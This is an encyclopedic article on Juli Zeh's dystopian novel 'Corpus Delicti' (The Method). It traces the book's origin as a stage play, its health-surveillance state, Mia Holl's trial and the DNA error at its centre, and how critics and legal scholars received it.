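# Juli Zeh's novel "Corpus Delicti" and its health-surveillance state, the Method

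## From the 2007 play to the 2009 novel: how the book arose and how its state works

*Corpus Delicti. Ein Prozess* ("Corpus Delicti: A Trial") is a dystopian novel by the German writer Juli Zeh. It is set in Germany around the middle of the twenty-first century, under a state called the Method (*die METHODE*), which justifies its rule entirely by keeping its citizens healthy. Health is a legal duty, and the state monitors every citizen's body to enforce it. German speakers usually call such a state a *Gesundheitsdiktatur*, a health dictatorship. The protagonist, the biologist Mia Holl, stops submitting her health reports after her brother's death and is tried as an enemy of the state. Zeh first wrote the story as a play in 2007. The novel appeared in 2009 and an English translation, *The Method*, in 2012.

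Zeh, born in Bonn in 1974, studied law in Passau and Leipzig and became known as a novelist in 2001 with *Adler und Engel*. She later earned a doctorate in law, and in 2018 the state of Brandenburg chose her as a judge of its constitutional court.

### A play for a festival about the Middle Ages

The play began as a commission. In *Fragen zu „Corpus Delicti“*, a later book of answers to readers, Zeh (2020) recalls that the Ruhrtriennale, a festival that stages plays across the cities of the Ruhr, approached her in 2006 because the director Friederike Heller wanted a text from her. Zeh had never written a play and doubted that she could. She asked whether she might mix dialogue with prose, and Heller, who liked adapting novels for the stage, welcomed the idea. The festival's motto for 2007 was "Middle Ages". Historical subjects did not much interest Zeh, so she took the motto as permission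 to write about a modern witch hunt, in which a young woman becomes an outcast and then an enemy of the state.

The names of the two main opponents come from that idea. Heinrich Kramer, the journalist who speaks for the Method, shares his name with the Dominican friar who wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum* (*Hexenhammer*, "Hammer of Witches"), a fifteenth-century manual that helped establish the persecution of witches. Mia Holl's name recalls that of Maria Holl, who endured torture as an accused witch in the Bavarian town of Nördlingen and won an acquittal. In the study guide *Textanalyse und Interpretation zu Juli Zeh*, Möbius (2016) calls Maria Holl only a possible model. *Unterrichtsmodul zu Juli Zeh*, a teaching module from Baden-Württemberg, treats the allusion as Zeh's intention. A coincidence seems unlikely, given that Mia's opponent is named Heinrich Kramer.

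Zeh planned this text far more than usual. She discussed it with Heller and with her husband, who is also a writer, and used few characters and no great leaps in time so that it would suit the stage. She wrote the first draft in about six weeks, in a small, hot and noisy flat in Rome, and the whole text took a good year. Then Heller fell ill, and Anja Gronau had to direct a text that Zeh had shaped for Heller. The play premiered on 15 September 2007 at the Zeche Carl in Essen, with Anne Ratte-Polle as Mia. The audience liked it, but backstage the festival's director remarked that the evening had succeeded even though Zeh had written a practically unperformable text. Zeh went home wanting to put the play away for good. About twenty theatres staged it between 2007 and 2019.

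### What changed on the way to the page

In *Deutungen zum Roman „Corpus Delicti“*, a set of extracts from the same book of answers, Zeh (2024) says she wrote the novel because of its subject, not because the play had succeeded. A play reaches only people who can get to a particular theatre on a particular night, she explains, whereas anyone can take a book off a shelf. The conversion took little work, because the stage text had no stage directions and every spoken line already had its "he said" or "she said". For a while she considered rewriting it all as a thriller, but her husband advised her to leave it as it was. Katharina Granzin, whose review for the newspaper *taz* Möbius reprints, believed instead that Zeh had added the "said Mia" only afterwards. Granzin thought the novel benefited more than the play from the mixture of drama and narrative, because the long narrative passages had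 weighed the play down.

In the Vienna master's thesis *Machtbeziehungen im Roman Corpus Delicti. Ein Prozess von Juli Zeh* (2014), Massar compared the play with the novel and found hardly any difference in content. The play has 49 chapters and the novel 50, because Zeh split one in two. The short chapters still work like scenes, and about nine tenths of the action takes place in four settings: Mia's flat, a hidden clearing in the woods, the courtroom and a prison cell.

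The narrator says "we" in both the play and the novel. A passage from the play, quoted on the Ruhrtriennale festival's programme page, *Corpus delicti*, defines this "we" as "whoever watches", a collective consciousness that is everywhere and takes care of everyone. Massar reads the novel's "we" as friendly and says it lifts the reader to a safe height above the events. The passage from the play makes that "we" less comfortable, because a reader who looks down on Mia from that height sees her much as the state does.

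In 2009, Zeh and the Ingolstadt band Slut made a third version, a *Schallnovelle* ("sound novella"). It shifted the emphasis more than the novel had. According to Möbius, it cuts back the murder story around Mia's brother in favour of health and surveillance.

Summaries of the novel disagree about Mia's age and the year in which it is set. Möbius gives her age as 34, while the publisher's blurb gives it as thirty. In the first courtroom scene the narrator says that she could pass for twenty or forty and that her date of birth puts her real age in the middle, which favours thirty but doesn't quite exclude 34. The play gives the year as 2057, fifty years after its premiere, but the novel is set only vaguely in the middle of the century. Möbius works out 2043 from one passage but also notes that another puts 14 July on a Monday, which fits 2042 or 2053, so no single year fits the whole text.

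### Why Zeh wrote it

Security politics was one of her reasons. In a 2011 interview that Möbius summarises, Zeh said that the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, above all the stricter security laws, frightened her and led her to read George Orwell's *1984*. It is harder to tell how much Orwell shaped the book. In *Selbstzeugnisse zur Gattungsfrage bei „Corpus Delicti“*, Zeh (2024) has an imaginary interviewer point out that she listed no science fiction or political dystopia among her literary influences. In 2008 she lodged a constitutional complaint against the introduction of the biometric passport. A year later she and the writer Ilija Trojanow published *Angriff auf die Freiheit* ("Attack on Freedom"), a polemic against the surveillance state, which Held, in *Juli Zeh Corpus Delicti*, suggests reading as a commentary on the novel.

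Her other reason, Juster (2023) reports in *Juli Zehs Corpus Delicti*, was that social success and even insurance premiums increasingly depended on how fit a person was, which led her to make biopolitics (the government of a population's bodies and biological life) a main theme. Juster connects this with a 2007 initiative by the German health minister, Ulla Schmidt, that made health insurance compulsory and allowed higher contributions or reduced benefits for people who had made themselves ill.

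Zeh wrote that explanation in 2020 and may have made it neater in hindsight, but she said something similar when the novel came out. In a March 2009 interview with the magazine *Stern*, which Möbius also reprints, she called the pursuit of health a substitute for religion. People once took illness as God's decision, she said, but without God the individual alone is responsible, and anyone who fails to be healthy and happy has only himself to blame.

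### The duty of health

The paperback edition of *Corpus Delicti* (Zeh 2010) opens with the fictional Kramer's foreword to his treatise "Health as a Principle of State Legitimation", now in its twenty-fifth edition. His first sentence repeats, almost word for word, the definition in the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) that health is complete physical, mental and social well-being, and more than the absence of disease. Held's worksheet for school classes prints the WHO's text and has pupils compare it with Kramer's foreword. The WHO goes on to call the highest attainable standard of health a fundamental right of every human being. Kramer instead writes that health must be maintained and increased daily into extreme old age, that it is "individual peak performance", and that it makes a person's strength of will visible. He ends by declaring that anyone who does not strive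 for health is already ill. This turns the right to health into a duty, which even a citizen without symptoms can fail to meet.

In a passage that Juster quotes, Kramer derives a political right to health from the natural will to live. He adds that a system can be just only if it starts from the body, because people are equal in their bodies and not in their minds. Zeh's own explanation, which Held reproduces, supplies the missing premise that the state acts legitimately when it acts on an interest everyone shares, and that everyone shares an interest in survival and freedom from pain. Kramer argues only that people would rather be well than ill, other things being equal. That is true of nearly everyone, but it does not follow that everyone puts health above privacy, love or smoking, as his argument requires.

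In a television interview that Massar summarises, Kramer also describes an early twenty-first century that had discarded nation, religion and family and suffered falling birth rates, stress-related illness, killing sprees and terrorism until the old order collapsed. He says the people welcomed the Method gratefully. The Method has had results. One of Mia's neighbours remarks that the common cold died out in the twenties.

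### What the state knows about a body

Citizens supply much of the data themselves. They file reports on their sleep and diet, submit blood and urine samples, take their own blood pressure and ride an exercise bicycle at home until it shows the required distance. The state collects other data without their cooperation. Massar lists toilet sensors that measure stomach acid and a chip in the upper arm that communicates with sensors along roads and paths. Juster adds the concentration of bacteria in the home.

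All of this goes to the authorities, and the opening chapters show it being used in a courtroom. When the public prosecutor raises a finger, the wall shows a citizen naked from the front and the back, then X-rays, ultrasound and a brain scan. Later an official doctor scans Mia's arm, as if she were a tin of beans at a supermarket till, and her medical record appears. Private doctors are part of the same system, and according to Massar they commit an offence if they do not report a patient's breach of the rules. Kramer defends the data collection by telling Mia that more exact information leads to more just treatment.

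### What follows a missed report

Mia's case starts in Room 20/09 of the district court, where the air is kept at exactly 19.5 degrees because people think best at that temperature. Sophie, the judge, works through a pile of files with Bell, who represents the public interest, and Rosentreter, who represents the private interest. All three are lawyers and know one another well. A man whose blood showed too much caffeine a single time gets a written warning.

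The next file concerns a single father with earlier convictions for nicotine and alcohol. He has missed several of his small daughter's compulsory examinations. The official doctor reminded him more than once and finally appointed a supervisor, who entered the flat and found the child undernourished and lying in her own excrement. Bell wants a sentence of three years, but Sophie settles on two, which the father may serve at home. She also orders a medical guardian for the girl and hygiene training for him. Zeh seems to have made this case hard for the reader on purpose, since most real states would also have stepped in.

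Mia's case is next. She has sent in no sleep or diet report this month, her exercise figures have dropped sharply, and she has skipped her blood pressure and urine tests. Sophie looks at Mia's good record, decides against even a warning and invites her to a talk.

Toilets and roadside sensors take readings automatically, but in these scenes people decide on any penalty. A doctor decides to send a reminder, a prosecutor proposes a sentence, and a judge bargains it down. Zeh leaves open whether a clerk or a program first noticed Mia's missing reports. The monitoring also has gaps. Mia and her brother Moritz used to leave the disinfected zone for their clearing in the woods, an offence under the Disinfection Code, and Massar finds no sign that the authorities ever troubled them over it. The officials' discretion makes the court look humane at first, but it also means that Mia's fate depends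 on who happens to be in the room. That morning Kramer has walked in without knocking, and when he hears her name he sits up and starts taking notes.

### Smoking, drinking and loving

The law classes nicotine, alcohol and caffeine as toxic substances and punishes their use. Food comes in tubes of protein, fruit, carbohydrate and vegetable units. Nail-biting counts as a septic hazard, and strangers avoid shaking hands.

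The Method applies the same reasoning to love. Only people with compatible immune systems may marry, and a Central Partnership Agency finds the matches. Moritz, who lets the agency find women for him, describes one of them first by the class of her major histocompatibility complex, the genes that let the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and then by her hips and hair. Citizens may stay single, but loving someone with an incompatible immune system is legally as serious as deliberately spreading an epidemic. In a passage that Held quotes, Zeh explains the rule as prevention taken to its conclusion, since people who choose their own partners risk having children with hereditary diseases.

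### Neighbours and newspapers

Neighbours do much of the state's daily watching. In a "watch house" (*Wächterhaus*), the residents measure the air, check the rubbish and sewage, and disinfect the stairwell. In return, the building gets a plaque at the door and a discount on electricity and water, and the residents may take off their masks indoors. The narrator praises the scheme as grass-roots democracy, apparently with irony. The scheme gives every resident a stake in the others' conduct. Once Mia is in trouble, the women of her house fear losing their plaque and press her to move out.

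Kramer helped to invent the watch houses and is also the most famous journalist in the country. His paper, *Der gesunde Menschenverstand* ("common sense", literally "healthy human understanding"), prints health warnings that the neighbours read. The Method treats a resistance group called the Right to Illness (*Recht auf Krankheit*, RAK) as terrorist. On television, Kramer describes the group as a loose network of intelligent people who lead inconspicuous lives, and he asks viewers to report anyone suspicious. A security service, Method Protection (*Methodenschutz*), pursues such enemies. Massar observes that everything the reader learns about the RAK comes from Kramer, who bends the truth when it suits him, so the group may not exist.

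Most citizens obey without being threatened. In another passage that Held collects, Zeh compares their life to a stay in a giant wellness hotel where the management settles everything. They do not miss freedom, because they mistake it for freedom from responsibility.

### From a warning to the freezer

The penalties start with a written warning and rise through measures served at home, medical guardians and hygiene courses to prison. In more serious cases the state can order psychological care, a personal supervisor, a stay in a resocialisation institution and lessons in politics and the Method. The most severe penalty is freezing (*Einfrieren*). Held calls it death by freezing, but the penalty in the novel is freezing "for an indefinite time", which suspends a life without formally ending it.

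Three professional judges and two lay judges, a housewife and a merchant, pass that sentence on Mia. Zeh prints their verdict straight after the foreword, so the reader knows it before the story starts. The judges convict Mia of activities hostile to the Method and of preparing a terrorist war. They also convict her of handling toxic substances and of refusing compulsory examinations, the kind of offence that Sophie's court settles a few pages later with a warning or an invitation to talk.

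## The trial of Mia Holl: data, error and freedom

The verdict at the front of the novel breaks off with the words "For the following reasons ...". Forty-seven chapters later, Judge Hutschneider delivers the same verdict in a chapter called "See above". The chapters in between explain how a missed sleep report can lead to a charge of preparing a terrorist war. When Kramer gets up to leave Room 20/09, the prosecutor Bell asks whether he has finished already, and Kramer replies that, on the contrary, he is at the very beginning.

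### Moritz's death and Mia's grief

Mia's brother Moritz was 27 when a court convicted him of murder. Möbius explains that investigators had found what they took to be his DNA in the body of a woman named Sibylle, and the court concluded that he had raped and killed her. Moritz denied it throughout. Courts under the Method are used to confessions, and according to Massar his refusal to confess unsettled the public. He accused those who would not believe him of sacrificing him on the altar of their delusion, and then hanged himself in his cell.

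A flashback, set no more than four weeks before the main story, shows Mia and her brother Moritz in a bare room of the remand prison. Moritz leaves Mia the ideal beloved (*die ideale Geliebte*), a woman he has invented to make his imprisonment less lonely. From then on Mia lives and argues with her. Nobody else can see or hear the ideal beloved, and both Kramer and Mia's lawyer begin to think Mia is mad. Massar points out that the ideal beloved, who has no body, is the only character the Method cannot touch.

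Mia believes in her brother's innocence as firmly as in her own existence, but she also believes in the Method. In a passage that Massar quotes, she sees herself as having to choose between cursing a system to which she knows no reasonable alternative and betraying her love for Moritz. For a long time she does neither. The ideal beloved calls her a "fence rider" (*Zaunreiterin*), an old word for a witch, who lives on the hedge between civilisation and wilderness. Mia replies that nobody has ever died of a shrug. The Landesbildungsserver's *Lösungshinweise*, the answer key to the Baden-Württemberg teaching module, supports the ideal beloved's view on the grounds that a person who is neither for the state nor against it has nobody to support her.

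Grief is also the reason for the missing reports. Mia sits in her untidy flat and calculates how much of her brother Moritz she still remembers. She says she cannot go on living with four per cent of him. When Sophie, the judge, invites her to a talk meant to help, Mia answers that no one can understand what she is going through. Her own skin feels like a net that has caught her, and she screams without making a sound. Sophie means well, but her court can recognise recovery only as a return to normal exercise figures and punctual urine tests.

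### From a friendly talk to a criminal trial

The legal scholar Heinz Müller-Dietz, whom Massar cites, divides what follows into four steps. The court first invites Mia to talk. Next it fines her for misusing toxic substances, because she has started to smoke. Then it opens criminal proceedings for activities hostile to the Method, and finally the state tortures her.

Kramer does much to speed this up. On the talk show *Was alle denken* ("What Everyone Thinks"), he presents Mia as a possible supporter of the Right to Illness. According to Marcus Schotte and Manja Vorbeck-Heyn, two other scholars in Massar's survey, Mia can no longer go back to being an ordinary citizen after this broadcast, although she has done nothing worse than grieve and smoke.

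Lutz Rosentreter, a shy lawyer who tears at his hair when he is embarrassed, becomes Mia's defender. He tells her that the law is a game in which everyone has to play along, and she lets him take charge. He secretly loves a woman whose immune system is incompatible with his. The Method treats this as a serious crime, and he wants revenge on the state. In a model answer written in his voice, the answer key has him admit that he is using Mia's case for his own cause and putting her in danger.

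Rosentreter objects to the Method on principle as well as out of private revenge. In a passage of the play that Massar reproduces, the young Rosentreter held the old-fashioned view that the individual needs protection from the power of the state, but his university taught that personal and general welfare agree in every case. If they did, a defence lawyer would have almost nothing to do, which may explain why Rosentreter and the prosecutor share a desk in Sophie's courtroom. Rosentreter's own love life is a counterexample, and Moritz's case turns out to be a far worse one.

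### The quarrel between brother and sister

In the flashbacks, Moritz and Mia argue about what makes a life worth living. In the main statements of his that Held collects, Moritz says that human beings have to experience their existence in pain, intoxication and failure as well as in moments of elation. He calls life an offer that a person may refuse, and he says the decision to live has value only for someone who could decide to die. If he is right, a state that forbids risk and treats suicide as a crime lowers the value of the lives it protects.

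Moritz's argument is weakest where it moves from choice to value. People value plenty of things they never could refuse, such as their mother tongue. His claim to a right to take risks with his own body is stronger, since his smoking in the woods harms hardly anyone else. But that claim doesn't extend to infection, where other people bear the risk, and the Method draws much of its support from the fear of infection.

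Moritz had leukaemia as a child, and the Method saved him by finding a bone-marrow donor through its huge databases and compulsory donation system. In a comment that Held reproduces, Zeh says that his sister Mia thought this showed the Method's good side, while Moritz, having come close to death, grew hungrier for life and came to regard the Method as oppression. But if the country had followed Moritz's principles, nobody would have had to donate marrow, and he might have died as a boy.

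Moritz would not have joined the Right to Illness either, because he expected it to impose another set of rules on him. He claims only his "personal reality". This position is consistent, but it leaves him with very little to say about how millions of people should live together.

Mia answers her brother as a scientist. She regards her body as a machine for moving, eating and communicating, and she sees no reason not to maintain it. At one point she says that the Method is "ourselves", and that it is reason and common sense. At this stage she has the stronger practical argument, since her brother is alive only because of the system he despises.

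### How a correct DNA match convicted the wrong man

The transplant that cured Moritz's leukaemia also led to his conviction. Rosentreter learns of the illness, traces the donor, Walter Hannemann, and shows in court that the DNA evidence leads to Hannemann.

A forensic DNA profile records how many times certain short sequences repeat at fixed sites in the genome. Everyone has two values at each site, one from each parent, and hardly any two people except identical twins share the whole set. Laboratories therefore treat a full match as proof that two samples come from the same person.

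In leukaemia, some of the blood-forming cells in the bone marrow have become cancerous. Before a transplant, doctors destroy the patient's marrow, and the donor's cells then replace it and produce the patient's blood. The white blood cells, which supply the DNA in a blood sample, now carry the donor's profile, while skin and hair roots keep the patient's own. Doctors match donor and patient on immune system genes, which forensic profiles don't use, so the two profiles normally differ.

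With invented numbers for three sites, the evidence in Moritz's case would look like this:

| Sample | Origin of the cells | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in Sibylle's body | Hannemann | 12, 15 | 8, 11 | 20, 23 |
| Moritz's blood | Hannemann's transplanted marrow | 12, 15 | 8, 11 | 20, 23 |
| Moritz's hair root | Moritz | 14, 17 | 9, 9 | 21, 24 |

The first two rows match, and the laboratory has made no mistake. The error is assuming that one person has only one profile. The tiny probability that two strangers share a profile doesn't prevent this error, because the two samples really do match. The match establishes that the trace came either from Hannemann or from Moritz's blood.

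The kind of trace also matters. The charge was rape, and if the trace was semen, the match points to Hannemann and largely clears Moritz. Sperm cells do not come from the marrow, so Moritz's semen would ordinarily have shown his own profile, although white blood cells in the fluid can add the donor's DNA. According to the answer key, Moritz had taken on his donor's DNA, but this is true only of his blood. Möbius writes that the donor must be the killer. The match identifies only the probable source of the trace, and a court would still have to establish that this man also killed Sibylle.

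The plot therefore depends on the police comparing the trace with Moritz's blood, or with his saliva, which also contains white blood cells. Testing a hair root would have exposed the error. Such an error is possible, and police in Alaska met a very similar case in the mid-2000s. Semen from a sexual assault matched the stored DNA profile of a man who had been in prison at the time. He had received bone marrow from his brother, and the semen was his brother's.

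Moritz's judges could have known about his leukaemia and transplant, since the state had his medical history. Massar reports that Method Protection was watching him even before his arrest, probably because of the leukaemia. Kramer, whose rule for such people is "once ill, always ill", planned to use the illness publicly as evidence that former patients tend to turn against the state. Rosentreter used the same medical history to clear Moritz. More data would not have helped the court, because nobody there had asked how a transplant affects a blood sample.

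### Why the state cannot admit the mistake

Most legal systems have a procedure for this situation. A higher court quashes the conviction, the police arrest the other man, the state compensates the family, and laboratories start asking suspects about transplants. Everyone involved could do this and still believe that health matters.

The Method has made such a correction very hard for itself. "Our society is driven by reason and reason alone," Kramer says in the English translation, quoted in Heyward's bookshop review *The Method by Juli Zeh*. In the same speech he dismisses the market, religion and faith in popular democracy. His state can therefore justify its rule only by being right, whereas an elected government can admit an error and still point to its voters. Massar draws on the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who describe a kind of power based on expertise, which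 lasts as long as people credit the expert with knowledge and shrinks when that knowledge proves false.

Rosentreter heard at university that personal and general welfare agree in every case, so one innocent man whom the state drove to his death in the name of the general welfare is enough to refute the doctrine.

Although the Method is infallible according to its doctrine, Kramer concedes to Mia that it has gaps, like everything human beings make. He calls it infallible only to the degree that a human system can be, and argues that no other system has so low a rate of error. On this view, the Method does not need to be infallible, and the state could survive the case of Moritz Holl. But the citizens have given the state their blood values and their choice of partner on the understanding that it knows best, and they treat the news of his case as more serious than a small error rate. Journalists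 begin to question the Method in public. Würmer, the young talk-show host who had admired Kramer, writes articles about its fallibility.

The state cannot undo the proof of Moritz's innocence, so it turns on Mia, the person to whom his innocence matters most. According to Juster, the proof makes Mia an enemy of the state, and her conviction serves only to restore the appearance of a perfect system. The judiciary removes Sophie from the case for alleged bias and sends her to another court. Her successor, Hutschneider, fears terrorist attacks on his family and wants a quick, harsh sentence.

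### Mia withdraws her trust

The proof of her brother's innocence ends Mia's indecision. She tells the ideal beloved that believing in a person, or even knowing that he is innocent, is not enough; one has to stand by him with one's whole being. In a public declaration, she then withdraws her trust, sentence by sentence, from a society founded on the fear of what is human, a law whose successes depend on the complete control of citizens, and a Method under which a person's DNA counts for more than his words. Finally, she withdraws it from herself, because her brother had to die before she understood what it means to live.

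Mia's declaration goes too far as an inference from the evidence. One wrongful conviction shows only that a test needs a safeguard, as the Mia of the early chapters would have said. She knows that her way of thinking has changed, and tells Kramer that she has given up rationalising and can now think with her heart. The declaration makes better sense as a political act. The Method claims to rule in everyone's interest and with everyone's agreement, and Mia announces that it no longer has hers, which she can do without proving that the whole system is unjust.

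Mia offers no alternative to the Method. She tells Kramer that people first called it Christianity, then democracy and now the Method, and that each time they took it for absolute truth. If all three are religions, she has no better order to recommend. Held's worksheet asks pupils to write a positive counterpart to her declaration, which Mia never does.

The ideal beloved then leaves Mia. She says her task is complete, because Moritz's last wish was for Mia to believe him, understand what had happened and remember him in the right way. Mia has lost her last companion by the time the police come for her.

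### The evidence against her

For a short time the arrest seems to help Mia's cause. Tens of thousands of people demonstrate for her release, according to the media in the novel. Kramer then produces the evidence the state needs. Massar describes him as both finding and inventing his proofs, and steering the trial from outside the court. He constructs a story in which Mia belongs to a terrorist group called the Snails. It sounds plausible because she works with dangerous bacteria, but she has been on leave throughout the novel and could not have used the laboratory.

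The chief witness is Würmer, a disloyal journalist, who testifies under pressure that he was the group's go-between, known as "Nobody". This single statement lets Kramer convict Mia, ruin Würmer and warn other journalists.

The state also wants a confession. Guards give Mia electric shocks, keep her awake with flickering light and make her lie on a bare floor, and she gets food only at irregular intervals. In court she sits in a cage while officials spray her with disinfectant. Kramer himself compares her treatment with the torture of fifty years earlier, roughly when Zeh wrote the book. Mia tells him that "Middle Ages" is a name for human nature, not an epoch. Torture doesn't change her convictions. Her namesake in Nördlingen endured torture 62 times and never confessed, according to Held's worksheet.

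### How far the plot answers Kramer

Parts of Kramer's argument for the Method are good. People disagree about God, the nation and the good life, so a state built on any of these makes some citizens live by the beliefs of others. A state built on the body and the wish to live can treat a biologist and a cleaner alike, whatever they believe. The Method also has results, such as saving Moritz's life when he was a boy. Kramer says on television that people resent the rules because the rules have worked so well that nobody remembers what illness feels like. Healthy people sometimes call vaccines unnecessary for a similar reason.

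Moritz's case weakens this argument. Kramer had told Mia that more exact information leads to more just treatment, but here the state had exact information and still convicted the wrong man. Kramer's rule of "once ill, always ill" also contradicts the idea that bodies make people equal, since it makes a childhood disease a reason to have a citizen watched. In practice, the Method ranks people by medical history and immune type.

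The premise that everyone wants to live is somewhat easier to defend. Rosentreter risks his freedom for a woman, and Moritz kills himself, so people clearly do not put survival first in all circumstances. Yet Moritz's suicide is weak support for a right to refuse life, because he wanted to live and the state had taken away the life he wanted. Möbius says Moritz kills himself when he realises that nobody will believe him.

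The fabricated evidence, the torture and the blackmail of Würmer prove that Kramer is ruthless, but an honest official could share all his premises and still be horrified by his methods. Zeh never shows such an official learning of the error and trying to correct it from inside the system. Sophie comes closest, but she disappears from the story too early. A defender of the novel could reply that a state without elections or an independent press will sooner or later produce a Kramer. That is probably true, but it applies equally to a dictatorship indifferent to health. Mia sees the difficulty before she breaks with the Method. She says that the devil lives not in Kramer but in the fact that Kramer is exactly as right, or as wrong, as his opponents.

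### The pardon

Hutschneider sentences Mia to be frozen. By then Mia calls herself the *corpus delicti*, the novel's title, meaning the piece of evidence that proves the Method's fallibility. That proof will last as long as her frozen body does, and she goes to the execution ready for this. Kramer attends, compares her with Joan of Arc, whose judges made her a martyr and eventually a saint, and grants her last wish, a cigarette.

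Then, in Möbius's summary of the final chapter, Bell arrives with news that the president has granted the defence's plea for clemency, and Mia is free. Kramer laughs and explains that the system will not make her a martyr, and Mia is furious.

Mia has good reason to be dismayed by her pardon. Maria Holl's acquittal declared her innocent, whereas a pardon shows Mia mercy but leaves the verdict standing. The people who demonstrated for her release have what they wanted and no further reason to protest. The pardon also takes away the one freedom her brother Moritz had insisted on and was able to exercise, that of choosing his own death. Mia must now go through resocialisation until she functions again as a citizen. If it succeeds, she will speak in favour of the Method, although she was meant to be the evidence against it.

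The novel ends before showing whether the state's victory lasts. The proof of Moritz's innocence still exists, and tens of thousands of people have heard of it, so the victory may be less complete than Kramer's laughter suggests. Mia takes no comfort in this, and the novel closes with the thought that only now is everything really over.

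## How critics, scholars and pandemic readers judged the book, 2009 to 2023

On 26 February 2009 Evelyn Finger reviewed the novel in the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit* under the headline "The Book of the Hour". Held quotes her as calling it an astute vision of the future and finding in it the great themes of the last two centuries, from freedom and justice to truth and propaganda. The broadcaster Deutschlandradio said Zeh had become "the female George Orwell of the present", a line booksellers use to advertise the novel. According to Held, reviewers often praised the urgency of the subject but had some doubts about the literary quality.

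### Orwell, Huxley and "The Circle"

Uta Wagenmann (2009) compared the novel with Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in *Die Diktatur der Prävention*, a review for the magazine *Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst*. In both books, she wrote, a few people doubt a system that almost everyone accepts, and the reader cannot tell whether the resistance group exists or the state invented it to justify repression. She also found the defeat of the isolated, tortured rebel hard to bear in both, because it ends in complete submission. This last parallel is looser, since Winston Smith ends up loving Big Brother, whereas Mia is furious when the state pardons her, and her re-education has yet to begin.

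The literary scholar Carola Hilmes was more interested in how the novel differs from Orwell's. In her 2013 review in Forschung Frankfurt, *Frei von Leid und Schmerz*, she notes that Zeh leaves out the party politics and the cult of a leader. In the Method the police enforce power, the courts make it legal and the mass media support it, and Zeh looks mainly at the judges and the press. Zeh also replaces the love affair with the question of whether Mia can trust her brother without being able to give rational grounds.

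Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) may be the better comparison for the first half of the novel. Its citizens are content, and Held's teaching material credits Huxley with foreseeing constant self-optimisation and genetic selection. Once the guards begin giving Mia electric shocks, the book is much closer to Orwell.

Zeh places the novel in a tradition that runs from Huxley and Orwell through Margaret Atwood to Dave Eggers's *The Circle* (2013). In Eggers's novel, an internet company persuades people to give up their privacy. Its heroine, Mae Holland, has a name similar to that of Zeh's heroine, Mia Holl, probably by coincidence. Zeh sees a related danger in companies such as Google, which turn their ideas for improving the world into technology and money, often where hardly any law applies. The state in Zeh's novel looks old-fashioned next to *The Circle*, because it compels citizens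 to hand over data that many people now give willingly to the makers of their watches and phones.

Two big newspapers and television shape opinion under the Method, and social media do not appear in the novel. Zeh says she left technology out deliberately because the book is about the mentality of her own day, and she rejects the label "science fiction" for the same reason. Richter (2016) seems to agree, since his doctoral thesis treats the novel under the heading "Literature on its Time".

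### Figures built to argue

Some critics found the book schematic. Klaus Dautel, whom Held quotes from a website for teachers, objected to its contrived and deliberately thesis-driven elements. Lucy Popescu (2012) made a narrower complaint in *The Method, By Juli Zeh*, her *Independent* review of Sally-Ann Spencer's English translation, which appeared that year. She found the conformist society "impressively plausible" but the dialogues between Kramer and Mia less successful, because they become "a battle of ideals". She thought some of the most powerful writing comes when Mia finally makes her stand.

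Zeh's own criticism of the book goes further than either critic's. She writes that the text is comparatively simple in construction, that its figures are prototypes of ways of thinking more than psychologically developed characters, and that everything they say or do serves her intention. She calls *Corpus Delicti* her only political novel and believes that politics in a text always reduces its literary quality. She says her other novels have no message that a reader could extract, and that the message of *Unterleuten*, for example, is as long as the novel itself.

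There is still a good defence of those dialogues. Zeh wrote them for the stage, where a few people in a closed room have to speak their convictions aloud. Kramer also rules largely by talking. Without his arguments, he would be just another policeman, and the reader would never learn why most citizens agree with him. The defence is weaker for Mia, who moves from one worldview to its opposite and states both in fully formed sentences.

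Zeh also defends political fiction by its effects. Readers told her that the novel had made them see for the first time what might be wrong with a smoking ban, or how narrow the line between prevention and paternalism is. She adds that literature lets readers look into other people's heads and hearts. That is true of many novels, but her admission that the characters in this one are prototypes weakens the claim here.

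The broadcaster Deutsche Welle recommended the translation as a compelling warning that shows "how a free society evolves into an unfree one". That description is strange, because the state is already decades old when the novel begins. Only Kramer describes how the Method came to power, and he has a strong motive to say that people welcomed it.

### "A little dictatorship"

The journalist Harro Albrecht raised the most substantial objection of 2009 in *Die Zeit*, three weeks after Finger's review. He argued that the state may compel its citizens to live healthily, because leaving people to themselves entrenches social inequality. He found parts of the novel so close to the present that he predicted readers would nod in agreement, a prediction quoted in a 2021 study guide on the library lending platform Onleihe.

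Albrecht could have cited the courtroom scene in Zeh's novel. The neglected girl in the second case needs the state to look into her home, and appealing to her father's freedom would not help her. Zeh answers in her book of questions that politics should address people's minds before their bodies, and that a good life depends above all on education. She believes that a person's freedom lies in the mind, not the body. But a sick or hungry child learns badly, so a government that cares about minds can't ignore bodies. Albrecht's argument supports free check-ups, school meals and perhaps a tobacco tax, but it comes nowhere near justifying a chip in everyone's arm.

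Zeh does not really reject health policy either. When her imaginary interviewer suggests that the novel is a pamphlet against it, she replies that this goes a little too far. Elsewhere she describes a dilemma for politics, in which trying to improve things is dangerous, making them worse is reprehensible and keeping them as they are is senseless. She also rules out doing nothing, since the strongest would then win.

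Doctors also took an interest in the novel. In 2009, Rosenfluh, a columnist for the Swiss medical journal *Ars Medici*, picked the German edition for his holiday reading. He opens his column, *Medien, Moden, Medizin*, by remarking that everyone is still waiting for the swine flu, and he finds the beginnings of Zeh's fiction in everyday society. The *British Journal of General Practice* later reviewed the English edition.

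### The lawyers' reading

Heinz Müller-Dietz, a scholar of criminal law, discussed the novel in 2011 in *JuristenZeitung*, one of Germany's main law journals. Massar reports that he divided Mia's case into a talk, a fine, criminal proceedings and torture. The division is useful because the first three steps look ordinary, since German authorities also invite people to talks, fine them and prosecute them. But German criminal procedure forbids interrogators to influence a suspect by ill-treatment, exhaustion or torment, and a court may not use a statement obtained that way even if the suspect agrees. Under the Method, torture follows the criminal proceedings, and no officer of the court stops it.

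Hilmes takes the legal reading further. She argues that Zeh, a trained lawyer, is writing about constitutional law and uses health only as an example to work through its problems. In her reading, the Method's justification is circular, because the state bases its health policy on its knowledge of bodies and then draws its legitimacy from that policy. There is no higher law against which ordinary laws could be judged. Hilmes adds that legal positivism, the doctrine that a law is valid because the proper authority made it, whatever its moral worth, cannot by itself justify a right to resist.

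The German constitution binds parliament and gives citizens a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is left. When Zeh objected to the biometric passport in January 2008, she could take her complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court. In the novel, by contrast, Mia's public withdrawal of trust has no legal form, which may be why the state can treat it as terrorism.

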